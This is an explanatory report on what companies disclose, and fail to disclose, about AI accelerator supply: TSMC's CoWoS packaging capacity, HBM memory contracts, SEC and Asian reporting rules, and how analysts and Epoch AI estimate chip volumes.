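# What is not disclosed about AI hardware supply: packaging capacity, memory and substrate contracts, and accelerator stocks

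## How an AI accelerator is made, and what companies must disclose

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for training or running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which are the best known, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data. A small number of companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, make and assemble the parts, and a few cloud companies buy most of the finished accelerators.

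Nearly all of these companies are publicly traded, so they must publish accounts. These accounts report amounts of money, such as revenue, the value of inventory and sums due under contracts. They seldom show how many wafers a packaging line can process, which customer has booked it, how many accelerators have left the factory or who now owns them. Forecasts of computing power and policies that depend on counting chips require this information.

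### From wafer to cluster

Production begins with the logic dies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but do not run their own chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the dies on silicon wafers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Some designers deal with TSMC through another firm. Google, for example, buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. The customer TSMC records can therefore be a different company from the one that ends up owning the accelerator.

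Three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack thin memory dies and connect them vertically.

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's process, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), machines first bond them side by side onto a wafer of interposers, the thin layers that carry the wiring between them. They then cut the wafer apart and mount each piece on an ABF substrate, a multilayer base that connects the package to the circuit board. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies the insulating film that gives the substrate its name, and Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the firms that build substrates with it. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, while outside packagers such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor do part of the work. Testing takes place before and after packaging because one faulty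 die spoils a package that also contains expensive memory.

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the packages into servers. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are usually built into racks of 72, with one Nvidia CPU for every two GPUs. Finally, a data-centre operator connects many servers over a fast network to form a cluster, and supplies them with power and cooling.

In Epoch AI's model, TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. The buyer must have the HBM before packaging can start. These lags are estimates, which Epoch treats as ranges. They imply that accelerators shipped in 2025 used logic wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025 and packaging capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025. Analysts think TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, so the capacity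 for that calendar year overstates what was available for the year's shipments.

Supply is also tighter at some steps than at others. Epoch estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Makers of phones and personal computers take much of the remaining logic, so accelerator designers can get more by outbidding them. For packaging and HBM, there were very few other buyers to outbid. Epoch concludes that these two inputs were the main limit on production in 2025. Its figures for packaging capacity come from trade publications because TSMC publishes none.

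### Capacity, output and five other quantities

News reports about "chip supply" may refer to any of seven quantities, and the differences between them are large.

| Quantity | Meaning | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | What a line could process in a given period | Wafers per month |
| Output | What the line actually produced | Wafers or packages |
| Allocation | The share of capacity promised to one customer | Per cent, or wafers |
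| Commitment | Purchases under contract but not yet received | Dollars |
| Inventory | Materials, unfinished goods and finished goods on a balance sheet | Dollars |
| Fleet | All the accelerators that a company owns | Accelerators, or H100-equivalents |
| Chips in use | The part of the fleet that is installed and running | Accelerators, or megawatts |

An invented example shows the difference between capacity, output, allocation and commitment. Suppose a packager can process 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 16 packages, and 95% of the packages pass the final test. At full capacity, it produces 152,000 accelerators a month. If the customer moves to a larger design that fits only 8 to a wafer, the same capacity produces 76,000. If HBM arrives late and the packager can start only 8,000 wafers of the original design, capacity is still 10,000 wafers but output drops to 121,600 accelerators.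 A customer with a 60% allocation has a claim on 6,000 wafers a month, whether or not it has made a commitment by signing a binding order for them.

Accelerators are harder to track after packaging. When Nvidia sells an accelerator to a server maker, the accelerator moves from Nvidia's inventory to the server maker's. It counts as sold but is not yet in any cloud company's fleet. It joins a fleet when a cloud company takes delivery, but it may still need a building, a network or a power connection before it can be used.

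Commitments and inventory are hard to convert into numbers of chips because a single dollar total covers goods at different stages of production. To make the conversion, Epoch AI has to assume that raw materials for accelerators are mainly HBM, that logic dies become work in progress once TSMC has delivered them, and that advance orders to TSMC and the memory makers are not on the balance sheet. It also assumes that half of the work in progress is bare logic dies and half is packages with memory already attached. Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes enough to check any of these assumptions, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its results would change if the true accounting were different.

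### What US rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that list shares in the United States. Its Regulation S-K governs the narrative parts of their reports, and its Regulation S-X governs the form of their financial statements. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, sets the accounting standards.

Outsiders use revenue more than any other figure. The standards require companies to report it by segment, and a segment is whatever division of the business management uses to run the company, which may be much wider than a product. Nvidia's reporting is fairly detailed by that measure. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue, with $102.3 billion from "compute" and the rest from networking. But compute also covers ordinary processors, some software and rented cloud capacity, and Epoch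 AI notes in the methodology for its chip-sales data that Nvidia does not consistently break sales down by chip. Google and Amazon record the accelerators they order for their own data centres as purchases of property and equipment, together with every other server, so their segment revenue does not include these chips. Broadcom's revenue includes its sales of TPUs to Google, and Epoch uses Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue as the starting point for estimating how many TPUs Google has bought.

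When revenue changes materially, Item 303 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in the SEC's *Subpart 229.300*, also requires management to describe how much of the change came from prices, volume or new products. This is the closest the general US rules come to requiring companies to disclose units sold, and a company can comply with a sentence about higher volumes of a new product.

If one customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount and the segment. It need not name the customer, so filings refer to "Customer A" and "Customer B". Until 2020, Regulation S-K required companies to name a customer whose loss would seriously harm them. The SEC then replaced that rule with a looser requirement to describe any dependence on certain customers. Names would not always show who ends up with the accelerators, because Nvidia's direct customers include server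 makers and distributors that sell on to the cloud companies.

*Commercial and Industrial Companies*, part of the SEC's Regulation S-X, requires companies to disclose the dollar amounts of their major classes of inventory "if practicable". It lists five classes as examples, but chip companies generally report three: raw materials, work in progress and finished goods. They don't have to separate accelerators from gaming chips, or one generation from another.

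#### The end of the contractual obligations table

An unfilled order for packaging or memory is a purchase obligation, and the disclosure rules for these obligations became looser in 2020. Since 2003, the SEC's *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis About Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements* and its companion provisions on aggregate contractual obligations had required companies to publish a table of the payments they owed under contracts, divided by period and into five categories, one of which was purchase obligations. There was no materiality threshold, so the table had to cover every contract in those categories.

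The SEC voted in November 2020 to drop the table of contractual obligations. The final rule, *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), took effect on 10 February 2021. Companies must now discuss their "material cash requirements from known contractual and other obligations" and specify the type of obligation and the period in which the cash is due. The table's fixed categories are no longer required, though an instruction gives purchase obligations as an example of what the discussion may include.

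The SEC argued that most of the table repeated the financial statements. Companies complained about the work it took, and one multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries wrote that the table had nothing to do with how it ran its business. Opponents of dropping the table answered that investors valued having all the commitments in one place, especially in a crisis. The SEC accepted that the table was not wholly duplicative and that dropping it could lose some information. It also acknowledged that accounting standards do not already require companies to assess certain purchase obligations. The standards require a note only on a narrow class of long, non-cancellable supply contracts, roughly those that helped the supplier finance its plant.

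Purchase obligations, the category least covered elsewhere, matter most for chip supply. Without the old table, readers no longer get a complete account of them in a common format across companies. The table never named a supplier or a product, though, so a reader could not have divided its purchase-obligation line between TSMC and SK hynix. Nvidia still reports a total for its supply commitments, but the company now largely decides how finely to divide it.

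#### Cloud contracts, leases and redacted exhibits

Sellers must report their remaining performance obligations, which are revenue under contract but not yet earned, and say when they expect to earn it. They may leave out contracts with an original term of a year or less. A cloud company's total combines rented accelerators with storage, software and ordinary computing. Tenants must similarly disclose leases they have signed that have not yet begun, if these create significant rights and obligations. The note usually gives a dollar total and a range of years, which can show that a company has committed to a great deal of data-centre space but not what will go into it.

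The contracts would answer many of these questions, and companies do have to file some material contracts as exhibits. Agreements made in the ordinary course of business are mostly exempt, unless the company depends on them substantially. In the contracts they do file, companies can black out some terms, probably including prices and volumes. The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* describes 2019 changes that let companies do this without prior permission if the information was immaterial and publishing it would do competitive harm. Companies must mark omissions with brackets in the text and a statement on the first page. An amendment in November 2020 made the test easier to meet. According to staff guidance in the SEC's *Topic No. 7*, a company may now omit immaterial information that it "customarily and actually treats as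 private or confidential", and need not provide the full text unless the SEC requests it.

#### Fewer reports, perhaps

US companies now file three quarterly reports and one annual report a year. In May 2026 the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting them replace the quarterly reports with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new form would require the same types of disclosure. With half-yearly reports, however, people making outside estimates would see rapid changes later and less clearly. For example, Blackwell chips went from about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to nearly 70% of its data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter.

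Under the SEC's proposal for semi-annual reporting, companies could still report quarterly, and the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) notes that Nasdaq's listing rules still require quarterly figures. At the end of July the SEC was still posting the comments it had received. A group of Wharton professors argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The SEC has also opened a review of all of Regulation S-K, which its chairman announced in January, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026).

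### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Most companies in the supply chain report first to regulators in Asia. TSMC has US-listed shares but is a "foreign private issuer". EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?* explains that this status requires only an annual report to the SEC, on Form 20-F. The SEC made parallel changes to that form when it abolished the contractual obligations table.

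Taiwan's rules make up for some of this. Listed companies there must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, as well as quarterly accounts. These companies include TSMC, ASE, Unimicron, Foxconn and Quanta, so outsiders can follow revenue at several points in the supply chain with a delay of weeks. However, the monthly figure is a company total, and TSMC's combines revenue from phone processors and accelerators.

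TSMC's quarterly results also divide revenue by process generation. Epoch divides the revenue from advanced processes by estimated wafer prices, then scales the result up to account for TSMC's market share. It estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers were produced worldwide in the 2025 production window. The same method cannot be used for packaging because TSMC does not report CoWoS revenue separately.

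South Korean companies file quarterly, half-yearly and annual domestic reports on a prescribed form, which has a section on production capacity, output and plant utilization. The categories are broad. Samsung, for example, reports memory as a whole, with no separate figures for HBM. Japan switched to half-yearly statutory reports in 2024, though its stock exchange still requires quarterly earnings summaries. Japan's domestic accounting standard goes further than American rules in requiring companies to name major customers, but companies that report under international standards can leave the names out.

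### Why the rules stop short of units

Form 20-F requires a company to disclose the productive capacity of its main facilities, which TSMC reports as a company-wide wafer total. But American, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese rules don't require companies to disclose capacity or units for a particular product such as CoWoS or HBM.

This is because management's discussion under Item 303 is meant to help investors assess a company's financial condition, results and cash flow, and a chip count helps with that only indirectly. Chip counts also have no obvious place in general rules that cover banks and retailers as well as chipmakers. When the US government wanted physical quantities, it made rules for a specific industry. For example, the SEC requires significant oil and gas producers to publish the information specified in a dedicated accounting standard, including the quantities of their proved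 reserves. The accounting regime behind that requirement goes back to the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, and Congress has passed no equivalent for accelerators.

Chip companies can practically report unit counts in their annual reports. Cambricon, a Chinese accelerator designer, disclosed in its 2025 annual report how many units it produced and sold, and Epoch AI bases its estimate of the company's sales on those figures. The figures combine all of Cambricon's product lines, so the number of flagship accelerators is still an estimate.

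### Why companies keep the figures private

Companies rarely explain why they withhold a figure, so their motives mostly have to be inferred. The main one is probably to protect their bargaining position. A packager whose customers knew it had idle lines would have to cut prices, and a buyer whose memory suppliers knew it was short of HBM would pay more. Because there are so few firms on either side, readers can learn a good deal about a single negotiation from one disclosed number.

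Customers also want secrecy. If TSMC published CoWoS output by customer, AMD could estimate about two months ahead how many accelerators Nvidia planned to ship. Supply contracts commonly forbid such disclosure, and a supplier that broke a confidence would risk losing its next order. Liability also discourages disclosure. US law gives forward-looking statements some protection, but a company that misses a published capacity target can still face complaints and perhaps a lawsuit.

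Companies do sometimes volunteer figures, often to persuade investors that demand is real or that their product is catching on. Amazon has disclosed volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and Micron has published estimates of the size of the whole HBM market. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Epoch interprets the Blackwell figure as a count of dies. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so that would mean 3 million accelerators.

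Such statements are the best direct evidence that outsiders get, but the speaker chooses the unit, the period and the exclusions, and usually rounds the result. A company that has given a count once has no duty to give it again, so outsiders have only one figure to check a model against, rather than the series that regular filings would provide.

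## TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Its executives make clear on quarterly earnings calls that packaging is a growing part of the business and that customers want more of it than TSMC can supply. Outside analysts' forecasts of CoWoS capacity for 2026 have ranged from 70,000 to 150,000 wafers a month.

### What TSMC tells investors

TSMC has disclosed a growth rate for its CoWoS capacity, but not the capacity itself. On the October 2025 earnings call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan recalled that the company had spoken a year earlier of doubling CoWoS capacity, and asked how much it would build in 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, answered that he would probably give the number the following year (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). He did not give it on the January, April or July 2026 calls. TSMC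 discloses more about its logic capacity. At its technology symposium, it showed a chart on which capacity for its 2-nanometre family would grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When an analyst asked about the chart in July, Wei said the growth would now be bigger.

Wei has become steadily blunter about shortages. In October 2025 he described both wafer fabrication and packaging as very tight. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that packaging was so short that TSMC had to work with outside packagers. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The July remark is good evidence of a shortage, though not of its size. A supplier has some reason to talk up a shortage, since it reassures investors who worry about overbuilding,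 but Wei was also welcoming a rival packaging technology from Intel, and a company with spare lines would be unlikely to send customers to a competitor.

TSMC's executives sounded calmer in October 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that chief financial officer Wendell Huang described CoWoS demand as strong and promised to ensure enough capacity. Wei added that yields were satisfactory but gave no percentage, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the packages TSMC starts is fit to sell.

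#### Revenue and capital spending

TSMC does disclose how much of its revenue comes from advanced packaging. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang put the share at about 8% in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and expected it to be in the low teens in 2026. Total revenue rose 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, so packaging revenue rose about 70%, from roughly $7 billion to a little over $12 billion. Packaging revenue includes phone processors as well as CoWoS, and its growth reflects changes in price as well as volume.

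Capital spending is harder to interpret because TSMC assigns 10–20% of its budget to "advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others" and does not divide the category further. TSMC spent $40.9 billion in 2025, so the category received between $4.1 billion and $8.2 billion. In 2026, it would receive between $6 billion and $12.8 billion of a $60–64 billion budget. On these percentages alone, spending on the category could triple or fall by a quarter from 2025 to 2026, and packaging could make up almost any share of it.

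Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July how much money went to packaging alone and suggested that TSMC report it separately. Wei answered that the company moves money to wherever the bottleneck is. He said some customers' products now need much more testing, so testers had run short and taken a larger share of the money. This plausibly explains why TSMC doesn't fix a percentage in advance, but not why it could not report the amount afterwards.

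In October 2025 Wei also would not say how much of TSMC's output goes into a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. In April he would not say whether the company would bring forward SoIC, its method of stacking dies vertically. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for the newest logic exceeded supply by 30–50%, he replied only that the gap was very big. TSMC also announced that it was building 13 plants in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging, but did not say how many were for packaging.

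### How analysts estimate the number of wafers

The most useful outside series gives capacity at the end of each year. Epoch AI takes it from SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |

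Estimates of this kind usually come from channel checks, in which analysts interview suppliers, equipment makers and customers. Equipment makers are helpful because TSMC must order specialised packaging machines months before it can use them. Suppose a maker of bonding machines tells an analyst that it will deliver 40 to TSMC this year and that it has half the market. The analyst infers that TSMC will receive 80. If each machine can process 500 wafers a month, TSMC will gain 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity.

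Small errors in these invented figures would change the answer a lot. If each machine handles only 400 wafers, the gain is 32,000. If a fifth of the machines are also replacements or go to a research line, the gain drops to 25,600. A late delivery would move some of the capacity into the next year.

Analysts can compare the result with what customers say they have booked, but customers tend to ask for more than they will get, and several may be counting on the same sales to the same cloud company. Wei said in July that he believed every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore uses its own judgement to reduce the total and checks the progress of data centres. An analyst who hears from only a few customers has less information.

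TSMC's remark about doubling is only a weak check on the series, because it limits the ratio between one year and the next, not the level. A rise from 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month would fit the remark as well as a rise from 40,000 to 80,000. Analysts who knew of the remark may also have used it to set their figures for 2025, in which case the figures' agreement with it shows little.

Packaging revenue gives a somewhat better test of the estimates. If capacity rose evenly between the midpoints in the table, TSMC could have processed about 645,000 wafers in calendar 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but its packaging revenue grew by only about 70%. This suggests that the 2025 estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. It does not refute them, since other packaging may have grown more slowly and new lines may have taken time to fill. If TSMC did process 645,000 wafers, it earned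 at most about $19,000 per wafer, even if all its packaging revenue that year came from CoWoS. A reliable contract price well above that would show that TSMC processed fewer wafers than the estimates imply.

### Successive forecasts for 2026

Analysts and the trade press have been circulating forecasts of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS capacity since 2024. The December 2025 forecast is from Morgan Stanley.

| Date of forecast | Wafers per month in 2026 | Midpoint |
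|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | 75,000 |
| Autumn 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | 145,000 |
| December 2024 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| December 2025 (Morgan Stanley) | 120,000–130,000 | 125,000 |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 130,000 |

The midpoint of the forecast range nearly doubled within a few months in 2024, then fell by 38% before the end of the year. TSMC could hardly have expanded and then cut its building plans that much so quickly. More likely, analysts were using different definitions or relying on different suppliers' hopes. The ranges also understated the uncertainty, since each was at most 10,000 wafers wide in 2024, while forecasts differed from one another by as much as 70,000.

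TSMC has never published the CoWoS capacity it reached in any of these years, so nobody outside the company knows which of the early forecasts was right. The autumn 2024 forecast is closer to the June 2026 figure than its successor was, but the June 2026 figure is also a forecast.

The last two forecasts agree closely, possibly because TSMC must have ordered by June 2026 most of the equipment it would use by December, which left analysts less to guess about. The analysts may also have been repeating one another. The same reporters and analysts talk to the handful of companies that make the equipment, and the trade press can pick up a bank's figure within days, after which another bank may cite it as confirmation. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing whom each analyst interviewed, so the two forecasts together are little better evidence than one. Given how far the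 earlier forecasts moved, an error of 20,000 wafers a month in either direction would not be surprising.

The June forecast came before TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July. Not all of the increase will add packaging capacity in 2026. Wei attributed part of it to higher equipment prices, and much of the rest will pay for plants that open later. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC left the budget unchanged in October.

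### Why two estimates of the same capacity can differ

A figure such as 130,000 wafers per month is usually the rate at the end of the year, so multiplying it by 12 overstates the year's production if capacity was growing. The midpoint of the 2025 range, 70,000 wafers per month, gives 840,000 for the year. Epoch estimates the capacity available for chips shipped in 2025 at 580,000–625,000 wafers, which makes the simple multiplication about 40% too high. The error is larger when capacity grows faster.

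Some totals also include outside packagers, which brings the estimate for 2026 to nearly 200,000 wafers a month. If TSMC has 120,000–140,000, other companies would have 60,000–80,000. Adding the two can count the same accelerator twice, because an outside packager may do only the last stage of CoWoS, taking the pieces TSMC has already bonded and mounting them on substrates. A sum is valid only if it counts capacity for the same stage at every company, which published totals often leave unclear. Nvidia also has packaging arrangements with Amkor and SPIL, which further complicates the split between TSMC and other companies.

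Installed capacity may also exceed what a company can use. Engineers have to qualify a new line before customers accept its output, and a finished line can sit idle for lack of memory, substrates or testers. Wei's remark about testers is direct evidence of this problem. If TSMC could bond 100,000 wafers a month but test the packages from only 85,000, a count of its bonding machines would overstate its usable capacity by 15,000 wafers a month.

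### From wafers to packages

TSMC and the chip designers do not publish the number of packages per wafer or the yield, so Epoch AI has to estimate both. Those estimates depend most on the size of the interposer, which the industry measures in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a standard lithography machine can print at once, 26 by 33 millimetres.

The example below assumes an interposer of two reticles for a Hopper-sized package, 3.3 for a Blackwell-sized one and four for a Rubin-sized one (Rubin is Nvidia's generation after Blackwell). These are round assumptions rather than Nvidia's specifications. Each interposer is a rectangle 52 millimetres wide, and the usable part of the wafer is a circle 294 millimetres across. The number of packages per wafer is the most that fit on a regular grid centred on the wafer, ignoring the width of the saw cuts. An off-centre grid can sometimes fit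 one more. A line with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month processes 120,000 a year at full use.

| Assumed package | Interposer | Packages per wafer | Good packages a year, 95% yield | Good packages a year, 85% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-sized | 2 reticles | 28 | 3.19 million | 2.86 million |
| Blackwell-sized | 3.3 reticles | 16 | 1.82 million | 1.63 million |
| Rubin-sized | 4 reticles | 12 | 1.37 million | 1.22 million |

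At 16 Blackwell-sized packages per wafer, 120,000 wafers yield 1.92 million packages, of which 1.82 million are usable if the yield is 95%. Moving from the Hopper size to the Rubin size cuts the number of packages by 57%, whereas a fall in yield from 95% to 85% cuts it by about 11%. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers but not the mix of products could therefore still be wrong about the number of accelerators by a factor of two.

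Fewer packages per wafer can still provide as much computing power, because Blackwell and Rubin packages each have two large logic dies, compared with one in a Hopper package, and the newer dies are faster. A wafer carries 28 large dies in the Hopper case, 32 in the Blackwell case and 24 in the Rubin case.

The mix also affects how much growth the forecasts for 2026 imply. In those forecasts, capacity rises 86%, from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later. If all the lines switched from the Blackwell size to the Rubin size over the same period, the number of packages produced each month would rise by only 39%. The actual increase in packages will probably be between 39% and 86%, because TSMC also packages smaller accelerators for other customers and won't switch everything at once.

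Wafers will become an even less useful unit of capacity as packages grow. TSMC plans CoWoS packages of 14 reticles and more. Fourteen reticles cover about 12,000 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for only five such packages even with no waste, and its round edge would reduce that number. Large packages also tend to warp as they heat and cool. Wei said in April that mechanical stress was a tough challenge but that he was confident of solving it. TSMC is building a pilot line for Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate (CoPoS), which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels to waste less area at the edge. In April 2026, TSMC expected production in a couple of years. Once production starts, an estimate in wafers per month would leave out the capacity on panels.

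### Can supply shares identify a bottleneck?

Epoch AI's finding that four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but about 12% of advanced logic, rests on a series of estimates. It first infers how many of each accelerator were sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. It multiplies each number by the wafers, packaging and memory that the chip requires, allowing for faulty parts. It then divides each total by an estimate of world supply during the period when manufacturers would have been making chips for 2025.

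Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gives each of these a range and a most likely value. It then draws a value from every range, calculates the shares, and repeats the process many times. The published figure is the median, with an interval that contains 90% of the results. The interval reflects variation within the ranges, but not the possibility that a range is itself wrong, for example because SemiWiki and TrendForce relied on the same mistaken supplier.

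Epoch's range of 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers looks too narrow. It spans about 7% of its midpoint, while the estimates of capacity at the end of 2025 span 14%. Interpolating between the midpoints of the year-end ranges gives roughly 590,000 wafers, close to Epoch's central figure. Using the low end of every range gives about 545,000, which is below Epoch's range.

The share is sensitive to errors in the estimates of packages per wafer and total capacity. If an analyst estimates that the four designers' chips required 560,000 of 600,000 wafers, their share is 93%. If 10% more packages fit on each wafer than the analyst assumed, the chips required only 509,000 wafers and the share drops to 85%. If capacity was also 15% higher than estimated, the share drops to 74%. Errors in the other direction would push the share above 100%, which is impossible, so the analyst would know that at least one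 estimate was wrong.

The CoWoS result has some value as a check because the two figures in the division come from different sources, one mainly from companies' reported revenue and the other from interviews about packaging lines. If they had been badly inconsistent, the share might have come out at 50% or 150%. But the figures are not fully independent, which weakens the check. Epoch also uses analysts' reports to estimate chip volumes, and analysts often infer Nvidia's future shipments from its supposed CoWoS allocation.

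A high share, even an accurate one, does not prove that there was a bottleneck. Accelerator designers would buy nearly all of a component that only accelerators use, whether it was scarce or abundant. Showing that packaging limited production requires evidence that the lines were full and that more packaging would have led to more accelerators. The CoWoS calculation bears on the first point because it compares use with capacity. The HBM and logic calculations cannot show whether capacity was idle, because their denominators measure what suppliers sold. For HBM, the denominator is Micron's estimate of the market's value, which Epoch AI adjusts to about $31.6 billion for the period. For logic, it is the number of wafers implied by TSMC's sales.

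TSMC's statements are the better evidence on packaging, and they support Epoch's conclusion about CoWoS without relying on wafer estimates. Wei described packaging as very tight in October 2025, when the company was packaging the last chips for the year's shipments, and said nine months later that packaging was holding customers back.

Wei's statements do not support the idea that logic wafers were easy to obtain. In October 2025 he said that wafer fabrication was also very tight. In January 2026 he said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and he later named wafer supply as the constraint. He may have been speaking loosely and including packaging. Even so, accelerators' 12% share of advanced wafers shows only that other buyers took most of them. Accelerator designers could have outbid those buyers if TSMC sold to the highest bidder, but TSMC calls its pricing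 "strategic, not opportunistic" and plans capacity with customers two to three years ahead. In April, Wei said that the company did not favour particular customers when capacity was short. A designer with a small share of total output could still have been unable to get more wafers in time.

There is a strong case that packaging was a main limit in 2025, but a much weaker one that logic was not. By 2026 both were short. Wei suggested in July that the gap between demand and capacity was bigger in packaging than in logic, but he gave no figure for either.

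### Intel's EMIB as an alternative

Accelerator designers can use alternatives to CoWoS, such as Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB). EMIB connects neighbouring dies along their adjoining edges with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, rather than with an interposer under the whole package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to the memory. Because the bridges are small, Intel can cut many from a wafer, and the package can grow without a larger interposer. However, the substrate has to meet stricter requirements because it must hold the bridges in exactly the right place.

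Analysts asked about Intel's EMIB on both the April and July calls. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said that some customers were considering it for very large packages, and asked whether TSMC would let a rival package dies TSMC had made. Wei said in April that TSMC supplied the largest packages on the market and would not "leave any business on the table". In July he welcomed EMIB-T, saying that TSMC earns most of its revenue from making wafers and that customers who find packaging elsewhere can buy more of them. He did not accept that success in packaging would help Intel win logic orders, arguing that if the two businesses were the same, ASE would already be competing with TSMC in wafers.

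Wei said he knew about EMIB-T from the newspapers, so his praise is weak evidence that it works well. His reasoning about TSMC's interests is more persuasive, because while packaging is the tighter constraint, each accelerator Intel packages frees some CoWoS capacity for another customer.

Intel's EMIB packaging also makes CoWoS capacity a less reliable guide to total accelerator supply. When nearly every leading accelerator used CoWoS, an estimate of its capacity gave a rough upper limit on how many the industry could make. That limit does not include accelerators that use EMIB. An analyst cannot correct the estimate by adding Intel's wafers to TSMC's, because a wafer of EMIB's small bridges serves far more packages than a wafer of interposers. The analyst would need Intel's output in finished packages.

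## High-bandwidth memory contracts and Nvidia's supply commitments

A packaging line cannot finish an accelerator without HBM, so memory contracts can limit output as much as CoWoS capacity does. The three companies that make HBM negotiate these contracts privately with accelerator designers. The most informative public figure comes from Nvidia, the largest buyer, which on 25 October 2026 had contracts for $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity that it had not yet received. Nvidia attributes most of the recent growth in that total to memory, but it has not published how many gigabytes it has ordered or what it will pay for them.

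### What the memory makers disclose

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron mostly describe their HBM sales in growth rates. In January 2026, SK hynix said its HBM revenue had more than doubled in 2025. That same month, Samsung forecast that its HBM revenue would more than triple in 2026 and said customers had ordered everything it was equipped to make. Neither company gave the actual revenue figures.

Micron has been more specific, putting its HBM revenue at nearly $2 billion for the quarter that ended in August 2025. It also estimates that the HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025, or $8.75 billion in an average quarter, so its share was about 23%. In December 2025, Micron announced that it had agreed on the price and volume of all the HBM it would supply in 2026, but it did not publish either figure.

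When a supplier says that a year's HBM is sold out, investors can infer that it does not expect idle production lines, but not how much HBM it will make or who will get it. Suppliers also have some choice over how much HBM they make, because HBM and ordinary memory start on the same kind of wafer. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs. A supplier can make more HBM by giving up sales of ordinary memory, but has less reason to do so when ordinary memory is expensive.

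None of the three companies publishes its HBM shipments in gigabytes, each customer's share, contract prices or cancellation terms. SK hynix and Samsung report quarterly percentage changes in shipments and average prices for DRAM, the broad category of working memory that includes HBM. But if the average price rises by 20%, outsiders cannot tell whether every product became more expensive or HBM, which costs more per gigabyte than phone memory, made up more of the company's sales.

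Suppliers and buyers have usually settled HBM prices and volumes about a year ahead, though some contracts now run longer. In 2026, SK hynix and Nvidia agreed to develop and supply memory together over several years, but press accounts of the deal give no quantity or price. A long contract gives the supplier more confidence to build a plant and the buyer a claim on its output. The contract may fix the price for the whole term, link it to a market index or leave it open for yearly negotiation, so outsiders can't tell from its length alone who bears the risk of a price rise.

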